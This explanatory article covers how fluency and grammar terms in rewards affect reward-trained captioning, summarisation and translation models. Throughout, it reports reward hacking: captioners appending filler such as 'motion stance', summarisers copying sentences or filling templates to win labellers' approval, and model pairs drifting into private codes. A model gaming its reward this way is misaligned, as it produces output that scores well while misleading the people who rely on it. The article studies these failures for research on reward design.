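# Grammar and fluency terms in the reward for image captioning models

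## How a captioning model is trained on a reward

A captioning model, or captioner, takes an image and describes it in a sentence or short paragraph. Captions make image collections searchable and describe pictures to people who cannot see them. Traditionally, a captioner first learns to imitate captions that people wrote, and then reinforcement learning trains it to write captions that receive a higher numerical score, called the reward.

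A semantic reward scores only how well a caption matches its image, and captioners trained on one began to repeat words and leave phrases unfinished. To counter this, Cho and colleagues (2022) added a second score for grammar in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*. A score like this, which favours well-formed text whatever its content, is a fluency term.

### Imitating human captions

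A captioner writes one word at a time. One neural network turns the image into a list of numbers. Another takes those numbers and the words written so far, and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "a dog on a", it might give "beach" 0.4 and "couch" 0.2. The captioner can choose the most likely word at each step (greedy decoding), draw a word at random according to the probabilities (sampling), or keep several of the most probable partial captions at each step (beam search). It stops when it picks an end-of-sentence marker. The probability of a whole caption is the product of the probabilities of its words.

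The first stage uses reference captions, which people wrote for the images in a dataset. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, worked with COCO, a public collection of photographs; their training set held 113,287 images with five captions each. For every reference caption w₁, …, w_T of an image I, training lowers the loss

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, I)

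where θ stands for the adjustable weights of the network. A captioner that gave probability 0.5 to the word the person wrote next pays 0.69 for that word. One that gave it 0.05 pays 3.0. Since every target is a sentence that somebody wrote, the captioner picks up grammar along with content.

Imitation has two known weaknesses. The first, called exposure bias, is that the network predicts each word from a human's earlier words during training but from its own earlier words in use. A mistake early in a caption therefore gives it input unlike its training data, and errors build up. The second is that the loss is calculated word by word, whereas people judge a caption as a whole.

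### Rewarding whole sentences

Reinforcement learning deals with both problems by letting the captioner write complete captions and scoring those. The difficulty is that a score based on, say, counting word matches gives no direct signal about how to adjust the network's weights. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, gets round this. It samples a caption c, obtains its reward r(c), and changes the weights so that c becomes more or less probable in proportion to the reward:

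∇L(θ) ≈ − (r(c) − b) · ∇ log p(c | I)

The number b is a baseline, which is subtracted from the reward to make the gradient estimates less noisy. With b = 0 and a reward that is always positive, the estimates are very noisy, and every sampled caption becomes more probable, with good ones rising faster than bad ones. Subtracting b does not change the average gradient as long as b does not depend on the sampled caption. This is because the probabilities of all captions sum to 1, so the baseline's total contribution is b times the gradient of a constant, which is zero.

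Rennie and colleagues set b to the reward of the caption that the same model produces by greedy decoding. This compares the model's captions with its own standard output, which is why the method is called self-critical training.

In an invented example, the greedy caption for a photograph of a dog is "a dog on a beach", with a reward of 0.90. The captioner samples "a brown dog running on a beach", which scores 1.20. The difference is +0.30, so the update makes the sampled caption more probable. If the captioner had given "running" a probability of 0.2, the gradient for that word's internal score is 0.30 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.24. A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the score. If the sample is instead "a dog a couch on", with a reward of 0.50, the difference is −0.40. The gradient for a word with the same probability is then +0.32, and the step lowers its score.

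The whole caption receives a single reward, so training reinforces a garbled ending if the caption's content is good enough to beat the baseline. Training also uses only the difference between the sampled caption's reward and the greedy caption's, so a fluency term cancels out when the two captions are equally ungrammatical.

Later work kept this scheme but changed the details. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, replaced the greedy baseline with one that performed better without extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) used the mean reward of several captions for the same image as the baseline. Cho and colleagues kept the greedy baseline but compared it with a caption from beam search instead of a random sample. They trained their captioners for 15 passes through the data on imitation and 25 on the reward.

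### CIDEr, CLIP-S and R@1

For years the usual reward was CIDEr, which measures word overlap between a caption and the reference captions. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed it as an evaluation measure. CIDEr breaks each sentence into every sequence of one to four words. A sequence's weight rises with how often it occurs in the sentence and falls with the number of images in the dataset whose captions contain it, so "on a" counts for little and "bald eagle" for a lot. CIDEr then compares the weights in the caption with those in each reference and averages the results over references and sequence lengths. With 48 references per image, CIDEr scores matched human judgments of which of two sentences was closer to the human consensus in 84% of pairs.

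CIDEr already measures grammar to some extent. Vedantam and colleagues included longer word sequences partly to capture grammatical properties, and shuffling a caption's words preserves its single-word matches but loses most of the longer ones. They also foresaw that people would optimise against the score, so they published CIDEr-D, a version that is harder to game. It requires correct word forms, penalises captions whose lengths differ from those of the references, and gives no credit for excess repetition.

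CIDEr-D was designed to be harder to game than CIDEr, but it still rewarded some incomplete captions. Rennie and colleagues used self-critical training on CIDEr-D to raise the CIDEr score of one of their captioners from 90.9 to 106.3, and three other overlap measures also improved. In early runs, though, much of the improvement came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a". They fixed this by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word, so that a caption that broke off in the middle matched the references less well. In the same work, training on METEOR, another overlap measure, raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5.

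CLIP-S needs no reference captions. It relies on CLIP, a model released by the AI company OpenAI in 2021. CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how the encoders are trained on batches of images and their texts to give matching pairs similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. According to OpenAI's *CLIP* page, the model must pick out which of 32,768 text snippets belongs to a given image. This training doesn't require the model to predict the next word, and it requires the model to distinguish a good sentence from a jumble of relevant words only if that helps with matching.

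Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the similarity into a measure of caption quality:

CLIP-S = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

The cosine is between the image vector and the caption vector. In practice it ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor 2.5 stretches this range to roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.30 gives a CLIP-S of 0.75, close to what ordinary captioners receive. On a set of 17,000 expert ratings, CLIP-S had a rank correlation with human judgement of 51.2 (on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), against 43.9 for CIDEr. That is a real advantage, but the captions in that test dated from 2013, years before CLIP existed, so none had been optimised against it. The result is therefore weak evidence about captions from a model that has been optimised against CLIP for 25 passes.

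The third measure, R@1, measures how well captions identify their images. A retrieval model receives only the caption and ranks all the images in a test set, and R@1 is the percentage of captions for which the right image comes first. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, human reference captions scored 29.5%, an imitation-trained captioner 21.8% and a CIDEr-trained one 20.9%. Training on CIDEr had not made captions any more specific, which is the main argument for trying an image-based reward. However, the retrieval model was a version of CLIP, so R@1 is not an independent check on a captioner trained on CLIP-S.

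### Over-optimisation and how to test for it

Each of these rewards is a proxy for what people want from a caption. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the measured reward while true quality falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it the same way, as the regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward.

The standard account of reward model overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who studied language models that answer written instructions. Human ratings were too expensive to collect throughout training, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked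 its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

They measured how far training had gone by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over texts that the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the probability it gives the text divided by the probability the starting model gave it. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. With d for its square root, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

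R(d) = d × (α − κ log d)

where α and κ are constants fitted to the data. The curve climbs, peaks at d = e^(α/κ − 1), and then declines while the proxy score carries on upward. Larger reward models and more labelled comparisons both gave better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

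A test of whether a fluency term reduces over-optimisation should train two captioners on the same semantic reward, one with the term and one without, and have judges independent of the reward rate their captions at many points during training. The term helps if rated quality peaks later or declines more gently. Better grammar at a single stopping point is weaker evidence, because the term may simply have slowed the captioner's progress along the same over-optimisation curve. Comparing the two captioners at equal semantic reward would help to separate these cases. A rising grammar score is weak evidence when the reward includes that score, and CLIP-S and R@1 are too similar to a CLIP reward to serve as independent checks on it. CIDEr is more independent, although it penalises correct details that no reference mentions. People are the best judges, provided they rate accuracy as well as readability.

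Fixing one visible fault may not move the peak. The 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms tried a correction for length, because longer answers are known to be preferred even when they are no better. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### The KL penalty

A different safeguard charges the captioner for moving away from a fixed earlier model, usually the one that imitation produced. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this form of reward for language models. In captioning terms it reads

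R(I, c) = r(I, c) − β · log [ π(c | I) / π₀(c | I) ]

where π is the captioner in training, π₀ the fixed earlier model and β the price of departure. Averaged over the captioner's own output, the second term is β times the KL divergence. Since the probability of a caption is a product over words, the charge splits into one for each word, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes implementations that levy it this way. A word to which the captioner gives probability 0.5 and the earlier model 0.001 costs β × log 500, or about 6.2β.

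Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why this tends to preserve fluency. Without the penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on whatever text scores highest, however odd that text is. With the penalty, the best policy is

π*(c | I) = π₀(c | I) · exp( r(I, c) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The earlier model's opinion of a caption stays in the formula as a multiplier. Suppose a broken caption earns 0.90 and a fluent one 0.80, and the earlier model finds the broken one 10,000 times less likely. Plain reward maximisation picks the broken caption. With β = 0.05 the reward advantage multiplies its odds by e², about 7.4, and it remains some 1,350 times less likely than its fluent rival. With β = 0.01 the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the broken caption wins after all.

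The protection therefore depends on how heavily the penalty is weighted. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep their models' text coherent and on topic, and found that letting a model move further from its starting point led to higher reward but less natural text. The penalty also can't distinguish grammatical errors from unusual but correct details, and it discourages both because both are improbable under π₀.

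Preserving fluency does not necessarily prevent over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given distance from the starting model, an effect they compare to early stopping. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, later formulated the penalised objective for a captioner, with the stated aim of stopping it from exploiting its reward. The original self-critical training has no such penalty, so once imitation ends, only the reward can keep the captioner's sentences well formed.

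## Fluency terms in rewards for text, 2017 to 2021

Summarization and translation models trained on a reward produced broken sentences several years before anyone trained a captioner with CLIP as the reward. Researchers responded by mixing imitation back into training, adding a language model's probability or a KL penalty to the reward, or writing rules against particular faults. These remedies generally made the text more readable but did much less to keep it accurate, and experiments on "language drift" in 2019 and 2020 helped explain why.

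### Mixing imitation with a ROUGE reward

ROUGE measures how far the wording of a summary overlaps with that of a reference summary. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used self-critical training to teach a model to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. Their reward was ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. They compared training on this reward alone with a mixed loss:

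L = γ · L_reward + (1 − γ) · L_imitation

With γ set to 0.9984, the imitation loss had a weight of only 0.0016. But γ also corrects for the different sizes of the two losses, so the imitation loss had more influence than its weight suggests. For a sample of 100 articles, five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which system had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
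|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone gave the best ROUGE score and the worst ratings. One summary from that model, about a Formula 1 race, contained the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitation model's summary.

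The mixed loss fixed the readability problem and kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1. However, it isn't a clean test of a fluency term, because the imitation targets are summaries of the same articles and the model learns content as well as grammar from them. That would explain why relevance rose too. Readable summaries could still be inaccurate. The mixed model's summary of the same race was mostly well formed but included a made-up team-mate for the driver Jenson Button.

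### A language model's score in the reward

A more direct approach is to pay the model for writing probable sentences. Zhang and Lapata (2017), in *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a system that rewrites difficult sentences in easier language:

r = 1.0 · simplicity + 0.25 · relevance + 0.5 · fluency

The simplicity score compares the output with the original sentence and a human simplification, and gives credit for appropriate additions, deletions and copied words. Relevance is the cosine between vectors for the original and the output. Fluency comes from a language model trained on simple sentences:

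fluency = exp[ (1/n) · Σₜ log p_LM(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) ]

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the n words. Four words with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.05 score 0.14. Averaging avoids penalizing sentences for their length, but it also means that one mistake lowers the score less in a longer sentence. If one word becomes 100 times less probable and nothing else changes, a four-word sentence loses 68% of its score and a 20-word sentence loses 21%.

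On news articles, human raters gave the reward-trained system 3.10 out of 5 for simplicity, compared with 2.56 for the same network trained by imitation. The two systems scored about the same for fluency (3.65 against 3.63) and for preserving the original meaning (2.94 against 2.99). Zhang and Lapata did not train a version without the fluency term, so it is unclear whether that term is why the system learned to simplify without becoming less fluent. The system still made some errors, such as "They were so sicker by the past".

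### The KL penalty in text generation

Ziegler and colleagues introduced the KL penalty to the training of large language models on human preferences. They adopted it from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others, including *Sequence Tutor* (2016), which trained a sequence model to maximise a reward while staying close to the version trained by imitation.

In one experiment, they trained a classifier to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews and used its output to reward a language model for continuing passages from books. Without the penalty, the model continued three different passages with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such text 99.97% positive on average. When they added a bonus for varied output, the text was still gibberish.

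Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model using the penalty and a reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons. People preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. They had been asked to judge only how positive the text was, not how coherent.

A programming error later showed that the penalty has little to do with content. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally produce nonsense, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text regardless of the opening passage.

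In a less dramatic example from their summarisation results, the models trained directly on human preferences copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written references in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the models had exploited a weakness in the reward with well-formed sentences, which a fluency term would not penalise. Summaries from models that paraphrased more were less accurate. For the model trained only by imitation, 8 of 30 Reddit summaries had no unsupported statements, compared with 26 of 30 for the copying model.

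*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used a similar procedure in batches, asking people to choose the better of two summaries and training a reward model on their choices. Unlike ROUGE and CLIP-S, which are not based on human choices between texts, such a reward can account for grammar without a separate grammar term, because people notice bad grammar when they choose.

### Language drift in a translation game

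Language drift occurs when models that have learned a human language are rewarded for completing a task and gradually stop using that language normally. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a game to measure it. One model translated a French sentence into English, and another translated that English into German. Both had learned from translated talks. Lee and colleagues then trained them together on photo captions, rewarding the French-to-English model when the English-to-German model gave a high probability to the correct German sentence. The English-to-German model also kept learning, so it could adapt to whatever English it received.

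Nothing in this reward requires the English to be English. Lee and colleagues therefore tried adding two terms:

R = log p(German | English) + β_LM · log p_LM(English) + β_G · log p_G(image | English)

The β_LM term measures fluency with a language model. The β_G term, called visual grounding, uses an image retrieval model to measure how well the English message identifies the photograph that the French caption describes. This makes it a forerunner of the CLIP reward, although here it supplements a translation reward.

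They scored both languages with BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference translations. The reward did not include the English references, so the English score is a reasonably independent check. For the jointly trained systems, they averaged the results over three runs.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German model trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
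| Translation reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| + grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| + language model (Wikipedia text) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| + language model (COCO captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| + language model (Wikipedia text) and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| + language model (COCO captions) and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With the translation reward alone, the German score rose by 8 points and the English score fell by 15. The English messages became so long and repetitive that Lee and colleagues had to cap them at the length of the French source. Adding the language model recovered most of the loss in English, and adding grounding as well recovered another one to two points. Grounding without the language model recovered very little.

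The size of the grounding effect is less certain than its direction. With the Wikipedia language model, the standard deviation of the English scores between runs was 1.25 points without grounding and 1.91 with it, about as large as the 2-point gain. A significance test favoured grounding, but it compared sentences from one run of each system, so it could not account for differences between runs. Training the language model on captions instead of Wikipedia text raised English BLEU by 3.4 points, more than grounding did. A fluency term seems to work best when its language model is trained on the kind of text the system is meant to write.

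#### What each term preserved

The two terms helped with different types of words. Lee and colleagues measured how often a model used a word of a given type when the reference contained it. Adding the language model raised this rate from 22% to 55% for the word "to" and from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the". The rate barely changed for nouns and verbs, and it fell from 32% to 21% for adjectives. Adding grounding brought the rate for adjectives back up to 33% and raised the rate for verbs from 18% to 26%.

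One French caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The system trained only on translation wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" six more times. With the language model added, it wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is much closer to English but omits the jacket's colour. With grounding added as well, it described the jacket as black.

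The formula suggests that this happens because every extra word lowers the log probability of a sentence, and "black" can be left out without making the sentence ungrammatical. If the language model gives "black" a probability of 0.05, leaving it out raises the reward by about 3.0β_LM. The translation reward may not make up for that, and the language model does not take the photograph as input, so its score does not depend on whether the jacket is black. The language model also encouraged words that were common in its training data, including quotation marks, which are rare in captions.

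#### How a fluent sentence can lose its meaning

A language model scores a string of words regardless of what the string is supposed to describe. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion". The sentence "Democracy is a political system" would score well on the fluency term, and it would also receive the task reward if the partner had learned to interpret it as a message about elephants and lions.

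A similar but smaller change occurred in one system trained without the extra terms, which began to use "punk" for "child". It did this in 15 of the 35 development captions where the reference contained "child", and its partner model could still produce the German for "child". No training data linked the two words, so the models had developed the convention together. A fluency term gives only weak protection against such a swap, because "a punk sitting on a rock" is acceptable English. Lee and colleagues saw fewer such swaps with the language model in the reward, and none when they added grounding.

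Their training curves are consistent with this. The system with only the language model produced slightly more probable English than the system with both terms, but its English was further from the references, so choosing between them by fluency score would have selected the worse system.

### Language drift in a captioner

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, found the same problem in a captioning model. Their captioner described one of two clip-art scenes, and a listener, another neural network, used the description to pick the scene. The captioner earned +1 if the listener chose correctly and −1 if it didn't. After training, people took the listener's place. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

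Before the captioner was trained on this reward, people identified the right image from its greedy captions 78% of the time. Reward training without a KL penalty reduced this to 62% and produced text such as "it is camping camping". The average log probability of a caption under a separate language model fell from −8.6 to −442. With a KL penalty it recovered to −11.8, close to normal, but people's accuracy rose only to 69%, which was less than half of the loss. One of the resulting captions, "mike is sitting on the tent", was grammatical but false.

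Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency, which they measure with a language model given only the text. Semantic drift is a loss of fit between the words and the image, which they measure with a language model that is also given the image. (*Curing Semantic Drift* (2025) uses this term differently, for a vision-language model that loses its grounding in the image while writing one answer.) Pragmatic drift occurs when the listener interprets a message differently than a person would.

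In an experiment to isolate pragmatic drift, a speaker chose among human-written captions, all of them fluent and true. When training also changed the speaker's and the listener's image processing, the listener picked the right image 96% of the time and people only 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. A person could only guess which image was meant, but the listener picked the right one, presumably through some private convention with the speaker.

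Preventing the listener from adapting was part of the remedy. When Lazaridou and colleagues trained the listener on human captions and then froze it, the captioner with the KL penalty reached 75% with people. Leaving the captioner unchanged and training a separate model to choose among 20 of its captions worked better, reaching 86% with the adapting listener and 87% with the frozen one. A captioner also cannot develop a private code with a frozen scorer such as CLIP, but it can still exploit the scorer's existing errors.

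### The trade-off between the task and the language

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, repeated the translation game with a different training algorithm and saw the same drift. German BLEU rose by 11.3 points, while English BLEU fell by 10.2. They also tried mixing in an imitation loss, as Paulus and colleagues had done. With an imitation weight of 0.1, the German improved but the English still deteriorated. Weights of 1 and 5 kept the English stable, but German BLEU was 0.9 and 3.6 points lower, respectively, than with their proposed method.

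Lu and colleagues' method makes a copy of the model, trains the copy briefly on the task, and then trains the original to imitate the copy's translations. Repeating this raised German BLEU by 12.6 points without lowering English BLEU. The English also became 11% more probable under a language model, but it was no more useful for picking out the right photograph from 20. When they stopped the procedure partway and continued with ordinary task training, the English began to deteriorate at once while the task score kept rising.

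Later the same year, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, reported that mixing in imitation could collapse late in training and that their own earlier method made the model worse at predicting human-written text. They proposed combining the two methods.

### Probable text and grammatical text

All of these language-model terms treat probable text as if it were well-formed text. Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, provide the clearest evidence that the two can differ. They trained a news summariser without any example summaries, under a fixed word limit, on this reward:

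score = 5 · coverage + 1 · fluency

The coverage score measured how many more of 15 blanked-out keywords in the article another model could fill in after reading the summary than without it. The fluency score was a language model's log probability for the summary, rescaled to run from about 0 to 1. Both scoring models were frozen, because models that kept learning might have adapted to each other in ways that raised the scores without improving the summaries.

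The summariser still exploited the reward. It repeated phrases, hit the word limit mid-sentence, and sometimes filled a template such as "X talks with Y about the Z" with keywords, whether or not the result was true. Laban and colleagues subtracted 2 points whenever a simple rule detected one of these faults. This was a heavy penalty, since an average human summary scored only 1.96 points for coverage. In the final models, each fault appeared in at most 5% of summaries.

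The summariser's average fluency score was 0.627, higher than the 0.612 for human summaries and the 0.508 for an older system trained by imitation. But when Laban checked 200 summaries from each system without knowing which system wrote them, 18% of the new system's contained an ungrammatical sentence, compared with 7% of the older system's. Laban was the only checker, and the older system mostly copied from the article, which makes good grammar easy. Still, the system with more ungrammatical summaries had the higher fluency score, and it was the only one of the two trained to raise that score.

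The score was also unreliable on text that nobody had optimised. A human-written sports headline about a footballer called Naldo received 0.16, and a plainer one about the businessman Carlos Ghosn received 0.75. Laban and colleagues acknowledged that their reward encouraged likely sequences of words, "but not necessarily grammatical ones". They suggested adding a parser or using a dataset of sentences that people had labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

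### What researchers believed by 2021

By 2021, researchers widely accepted that a reward for content needed something to keep the language from degrading, and that a language model's probability or a KL penalty could prevent the worst breakdowns. Lee and colleagues thought their findings applied generally to language models trained on a reward. Researchers agreed less on the best method. Lu and colleagues objected that adding language scores and KL terms required extra data and ad hoc adjustment of the reward for each task.

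Few researchers expected a fluency term to keep text accurate. Lee and colleagues had concluded that meaning needed a separate constraint, and Laban and colleagues wanted to add a fact-checking model to their reward. In captioning, an image-text score such as CLIP-S could constrain meaning, but the reward still needed a term for grammar. A classifier trained to recognise bad sentences could score grammar more directly than a language model's probability, and it would not have to penalise a correct caption for containing rare words.

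## CLIP as the reward, and the broken captions that followed, 2021 to 2022

In 2021, Hessel and colleagues ended their paper on CLIP-S by proposing it as a reward for captioners, and Cho and colleagues tried this a year later. With CLIP-S as the only reward, their captioner's output identified images better than human captions did, but the sentences were ungrammatical.

### Why researchers wanted to replace CIDEr

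A captioner trained on CIDEr learns to write what most people would write about a picture. COCO's reference captions usually mention only the most prominent objects, so common phrases score higher than details. For a photograph of cyclists passing a restaurant, Cho and colleagues' CIDEr-trained captioner wrote "a group of people riding bikes down a city street", which would fit many other pictures. The restaurant has a blue sign, but none of the five references mentions it, so a caption that did would probably score lower. CIDEr can also rank a worse caption above a better one. In an example from *L-CLIPScore* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a photograph shows pigs under a tree, and the worse of two captions got the higher CIDEr score because it shared the words "a tree" with the references.

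Before CLIP, several groups had rewarded captioners when a retrieval model could find the right image from the caption. They also kept a word-overlap score in the reward and had to balance the two carefully. CLIP-S looked good enough to use alone. Besides its higher correlation with human ratings, it was fast, scoring about 4,000 captions a minute on one consumer graphics card. Hessel and colleagues also tested it on pairs of captions, one with a wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIP-S gave the correct caption the higher score 87% of the time, compared with 83% for CIDEr with one reference and 91% with four. To rule out memorisation, they tried 250 of their own photographs that had never been online. Given two captions, CLIP-S gave the higher score to the one most of them preferred 86% of the time, compared with 72% for always choosing the shorter caption.

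CLIP-S did worse than CIDEr when both captions were correct and written by people, matching human preferences 56.5% of the time, against 65.1% for CIDEr. None of these tests deliberately compared a broken sentence with a good one.

### Why jumbled captions score well

In CLIP's training on batches of images and captions, with sᵢⱼ for the scaled cosine between image i and caption j, the loss for image i is

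Lᵢ = − log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

and each caption has a corresponding loss over the images. The loss is low when the right caption scores well above the others in the batch. Suppose the text encoder ignored word order and gave "the horse is eating the grass" the same vector as "grass the eating horse is the". If the other captions were about kitchens and trains, the loss could be just as low, because none of them mentions a horse. Word order would matter only if the batch contained another image that the same words could describe, such as a man chasing a dog alongside a dog chasing a man.

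Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, argued that ordinary datasets contain too few such cases to teach a model word order. When they shuffled all the words in COCO's captions, the share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right image first among 5,000 (R@1) fell from 30.1% to 20.5%. They call the losses marginal for most of the models they tested, but CLIP's R@1 fell by about a third, so word order has some effect on its scores. CLIP still found the right image from a shuffled caption about 1,000 times more often than random guessing would.

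Another test compared CLIP's score for a caption with its scores for four rearrangements of it. In one example, "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" becomes "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair". CLIP scored the original highest for 46% of COCO captions, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The best evidence for their explanation comes from further training. When they trained CLIP on COCO captions in the usual way, R@1 rose from 30% to 42%, but the share of correctly ordered captions it chose fell from 46% to 36%. When they added captions with swapped words to the batches as wrong answers, the share rose to 86%, and R@1 was 41%, almost the same as with the usual training. CLIP can therefore learn word order if its training requires it, but it can also get better at matching without learning it. These figures come from single training runs,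 although the differences are large.

CLIP also has trouble with word swaps that leave the grammar intact. Given pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", it scored the correct caption higher only 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A fluency term would not help, because both sentences are well formed.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, later found some of the missing information in CLIP's vectors. For pictures of coloured shapes, CLIP chose the correct description over one with the colours swapped 56% of the time, close to guessing. But a linear classifier could tell which colour belonged to which shape with 96% accuracy from the image vector alone and 100% from the text vector alone. The text result is weaker evidence, because a classifier still reached 85%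 with a text encoder trained to ignore which colour went with which shape. Even so, comparing image and text seems to lose information about sentence structure that the text vector contains, so a grammar classifier might work from that vector even though CLIP-S barely reflects grammar.

### More objects or better grammar

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023) tested CLIP-S in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*. They made 214,354 sentences from questions and answers about photographs and shuffled the words of each. CLIP-S failed to score the correct sentence above the shuffled one in 34% of cases. The failure rate was 9% for UMIC, a score based on an image-text model trained to separate reference captions from corrupted ones.

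They also wrote simple sentences, such as "There is a person and a sports ball", naming one, two or three objects in each of 19,412 photographs, and shuffled those too. The table gives the average scores, with each measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Objects named | CLIP-S, correct order | CLIP-S, shuffled | UMIC, correct order | UMIC, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.449 | 0.445 | 0.205 | 0.139 |
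| Two | 0.512 | 0.499 | 0.212 | 0.148 |
| Three | 0.561 | 0.540 | 0.195 | 0.169 |

Shuffling the words of a sentence that named two objects lowered its CLIP-S by 0.013, while naming a third object raised it by 0.049, so shuffled sentences with three objects outscored correct sentences with two. A captioner trained on CLIP-S can therefore get a higher reward by adding another relevant word than by keeping its words in order.

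The extra word doesn't have to make sense either. For one photograph of a giraffe, "The color of the grass is giraffe" had a CLIP-S of 0.736, while the correct sentence, "The color of the grass is brown", had 0.405.

### What the captioner wrote

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* shows captions from the two rewards side by side. The longer ones are shortened here.

| Photograph | Trained on CIDEr | Trained on CLIP-S |
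|---|---|---|
| Elephant | two elephants standing next to a tree in a zoo | two adult adult and baby elephant near a tree … motion stance ear stance |
| Cyclist and train | a man riding a bike next to a train | older adult male riding a bicycle near a red and commuter train … motion stance ear stance |
| Zebra | a zebra standing in the snow next to a brick wall | a adult zebra wearing black and grey stripes … grey stance position stance |

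The CLIP-S captions contain more detail, such as the rider's age and the colour of the train, but they aren't always more accurate or complete. The references describe a single elephant, so both captions get the number wrong, and the CLIP-S caption adds a baby. The zebra caption leaves out the snow, which all five references mention.

All seven CLIP-S captions that Cho and colleagues published end in some combination of "motion", "stance" and "position". The same four words follow the elephant and the cyclist, so they can hardly describe either picture. More likely, these words slightly raise the similarity score for many different images, and training reinforced them whenever they helped a caption score higher than the greedy one. Cho and colleagues do not explain why these particular words worked. One caption breaks off after a single letter, as if cut off at a length limit.

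### The same collapse with three image encoders

*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with three image encoders, again using only CLIP-S as the reward. The results include SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in the references, so it depends less on exact wording than CIDEr does. The last column is the average number of repeated words per caption.

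| Image encoder | Training | CLIP-S | CIDEr | SPICE | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | Imitation | 0.743 | 109.8 | 20.3 | 1.5 |
| RN50 | CLIP-S reward | 0.804 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 11.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | Imitation | 0.755 | 112.4 | 20.5 | 1.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP-S reward | 0.851 | 1.1 | 18.5 | 11.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | Imitation | 0.758 | 126.6 | 23.3 | 1.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP-S reward | 0.865 | 1.1 | 15.3 | 8.8 |

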